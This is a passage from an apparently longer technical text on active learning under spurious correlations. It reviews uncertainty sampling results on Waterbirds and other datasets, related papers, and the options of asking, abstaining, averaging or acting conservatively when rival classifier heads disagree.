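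Tamkin and colleagues tested whether a simple strategy finds useful questions without a list of candidate concepts. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on a small labelled set, requested labels for the inputs it was least confident about, and repeated the process. On Waterbirds, where 95% of the birds appeared on their usual background, this strategy needed a fifth as many labels as random choice to reach the same accuracy. With the same number of labels, it was 11 percentage points more accurate, mostly because of birds on unusual backgrounds, whose labels it requested far more often than chance.

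The saving was smaller on the other datasets. Random choice needed 1.8 times as many labels as uncertainty sampling on wildlife photographs, 1.6 times as many on pictures of people near trees or buildings, and 1.3 times as many on product reviews. On tissue slides and satellite images, uncertainty sampling did no better than random choice, or worse. Networks without pretraining gained nothing from uncertainty sampling and sometimes lost accuracy.

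Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps by making concepts easier to separate with a linear classifier. Linear classifiers identified both bird type and background correctly 40% of the time on pretrained features and 31% on untrained ones, compared with 25% for guessing. This difference supports the explanation but is modest.

A single model's uncertainty can also miss concept ambiguity, as in the tank parable. Suppose the network outputs *a* and 3*g*, so that the background feature is three times as strong, and the trained head has weights (0.5, 1.5). It gives a cow on grass a score of 5 and a cow on sand a score of −4, so it classifies the cow on sand as a camel with 98% confidence. Uncertainty sampling would instead select a blurred cow on grass whose features are half as strong, because the head's confidence in that label is only 92%. Yet the head (5, 0) fits the training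 photographs equally well and classifies the cow on sand as a cow.

Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty sampling works with very few labels. *Plex* (2022) reports that pretrained models needed 20–30% fewer labels with a form of uncertainty sampling than with random choice. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024) argues that uncertainty sampling does worse than random choice with about ten labels per class, because the model isn't yet good enough to give reliable uncertainty estimates.

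*Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* (Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues, 2024) tested linear heads on frozen features from the image network DINOv2. The table shows accuracy with an average of four labels per class, starting from randomly chosen examples. The clustered version divides a larger group of uncertain images into clusters and requests a label for one image in each.

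| Dataset | Random choice | Least confident | Least confident, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 78.7% | 74.7% | 86.7% |
| Food101 | 77.2% | 63.5% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.8% | 74.4% | 90.0% |
| DomainNet-Real | 73.1% | 64.5% | 78.4% |

Uncertainty sampling alone did worse than random choice on all four datasets, but adding variety reversed this. Gupte and colleagues did not use confounded labels, so their results show how to learn many classes efficiently but not how to choose between rival concepts.

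In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) compared a fully trained network with an earlier version of itself, requested labels for inputs on which the two disagreed, and fine-tuned the last layer on those inputs. With as few as 20 requested labels, worst-group accuracy was 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on a hair-colour task. Retraining the last layer on a larger set with known groups gave 92.4% and 87.0%. However, LaBonte and colleagues still used some group labels to choose their settings, and the training data already included a few examples of every group.

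### When a useful answer changes little

Requesting labels for the right examples doesn't guarantee that those labels will change the classifier. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with 4,500 labels and added 500. With uncertainty sampling, 35.8% of the requested examples broke the unintended correlation, compared with 3.6% for random choice. On pictures that join a digit to another image, this raised accuracy on such examples from 25.4% to 40.6%. On online comments, accuracy barely changed (40.3% against 40.1%).

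One proposed reason is that a few new labels have little influence on an average over thousands. Another is that a large network can memorise exceptions without changing its general rule.

Both problems can affect linear heads. With 5,000 labels and a slack of one percentage point in the error rate, a background head that otherwise fits perfectly stays in the Rashomon set until more than 50 labels contradict it. A head can also memorise an exception. Suppose the only labelled cow on sand has a value of 1 on a third feature that is 0 in all other photographs. The head (0, 1, 2) classifies this cow correctly but still classifies every other cow on sand as a camel. Its norm is 2.24 and the animal head's is 1, so a norm limit between 1 and 2.24 would exclude it.

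Chew and Wang instead use the new labels to test whether learning from the old ones generalises. Their method takes a trial training step on the old labels, measures the loss on the new ones, and adjusts the network to reduce that loss too. This raised accuracy to 53.3% on the joined pictures and 58.0% on the comments. They mainly compare their method with adding the labels in the ordinary way, so it is unclear how much of the improvement they could have achieved just by giving the new labels more weight.

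### Ask, abstain, average or act conservatively

Of these responses, only asking a person can resolve the ambiguity. Tamkin and colleagues point out that it takes human time, needs fairly reliable answers and works only if the unlabelled data include a suitable example. Without a photograph of a cow on sand, for instance, there is nothing to ask about. A system that asks about every disagreement may also waste questions on graininess.

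Abstaining postpones the decision or passes it to someone else. Jain and colleagues describe a method by Cooper and colleagues that combines several models and withholds a prediction when they disagree too much. This is sensible if few inputs are ambiguous and the decision can wait. With 100 labelled examples, 768 features and no limit on the weights, a strict version that requires every head to agree would abstain on every new input in general position. Abstaining also fails when delay is harmful, as in an emergency ward.

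Averaging the scores of all the heads in an ellipsoid gives the same predictions as the best head, ŵ. Every head ŵ + δ in the set has a matching head ŵ − δ, and their average score on an input x is ŵ·x, the best head's score. At least one head in each pair agrees with the best head's label, so a majority vote gives that label too. Averaging a few sampled heads may reduce random variation, but it can also blend two concepts into a rule nobody intended. In the earlier example with two kinds of target photograph, the half-and-half head was wrong on half of those photographs whichever concept was intended.

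When places are scarce, averaging also hides how many selections are equally good, as Jain and colleagues found for an ensemble in their healthcare study. They describe proposals to choose a model at random, or to randomise decisions about people whose predictions vary a lot, so that the same people don't lose out everywhere. This spreads the errors more fairly, though the labels remain as unclear as before.

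Acting conservatively means choosing the action whose worst result, across all heads in the set, is least bad. Turbal and colleagues apply this principle to loan applications by recommending only changes that would get the applicant approved under every head in their ellipsoid. A clinic could likewise order a biopsy if any head in the set classifies a lesion as malignant. But the decision then depends on the most extreme head, even if that head relies on a meaningless feature, and with a large enough set, every patient would get a biopsy. If both errors are serious, such as withholding a vital drug or giving a dangerous one, there may be no safe action.

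If the features don't capture the ambiguity, as when they represent only the background, all the heads agree. No disagreement then prompts the system to ask a question, abstain or choose more cautiously.
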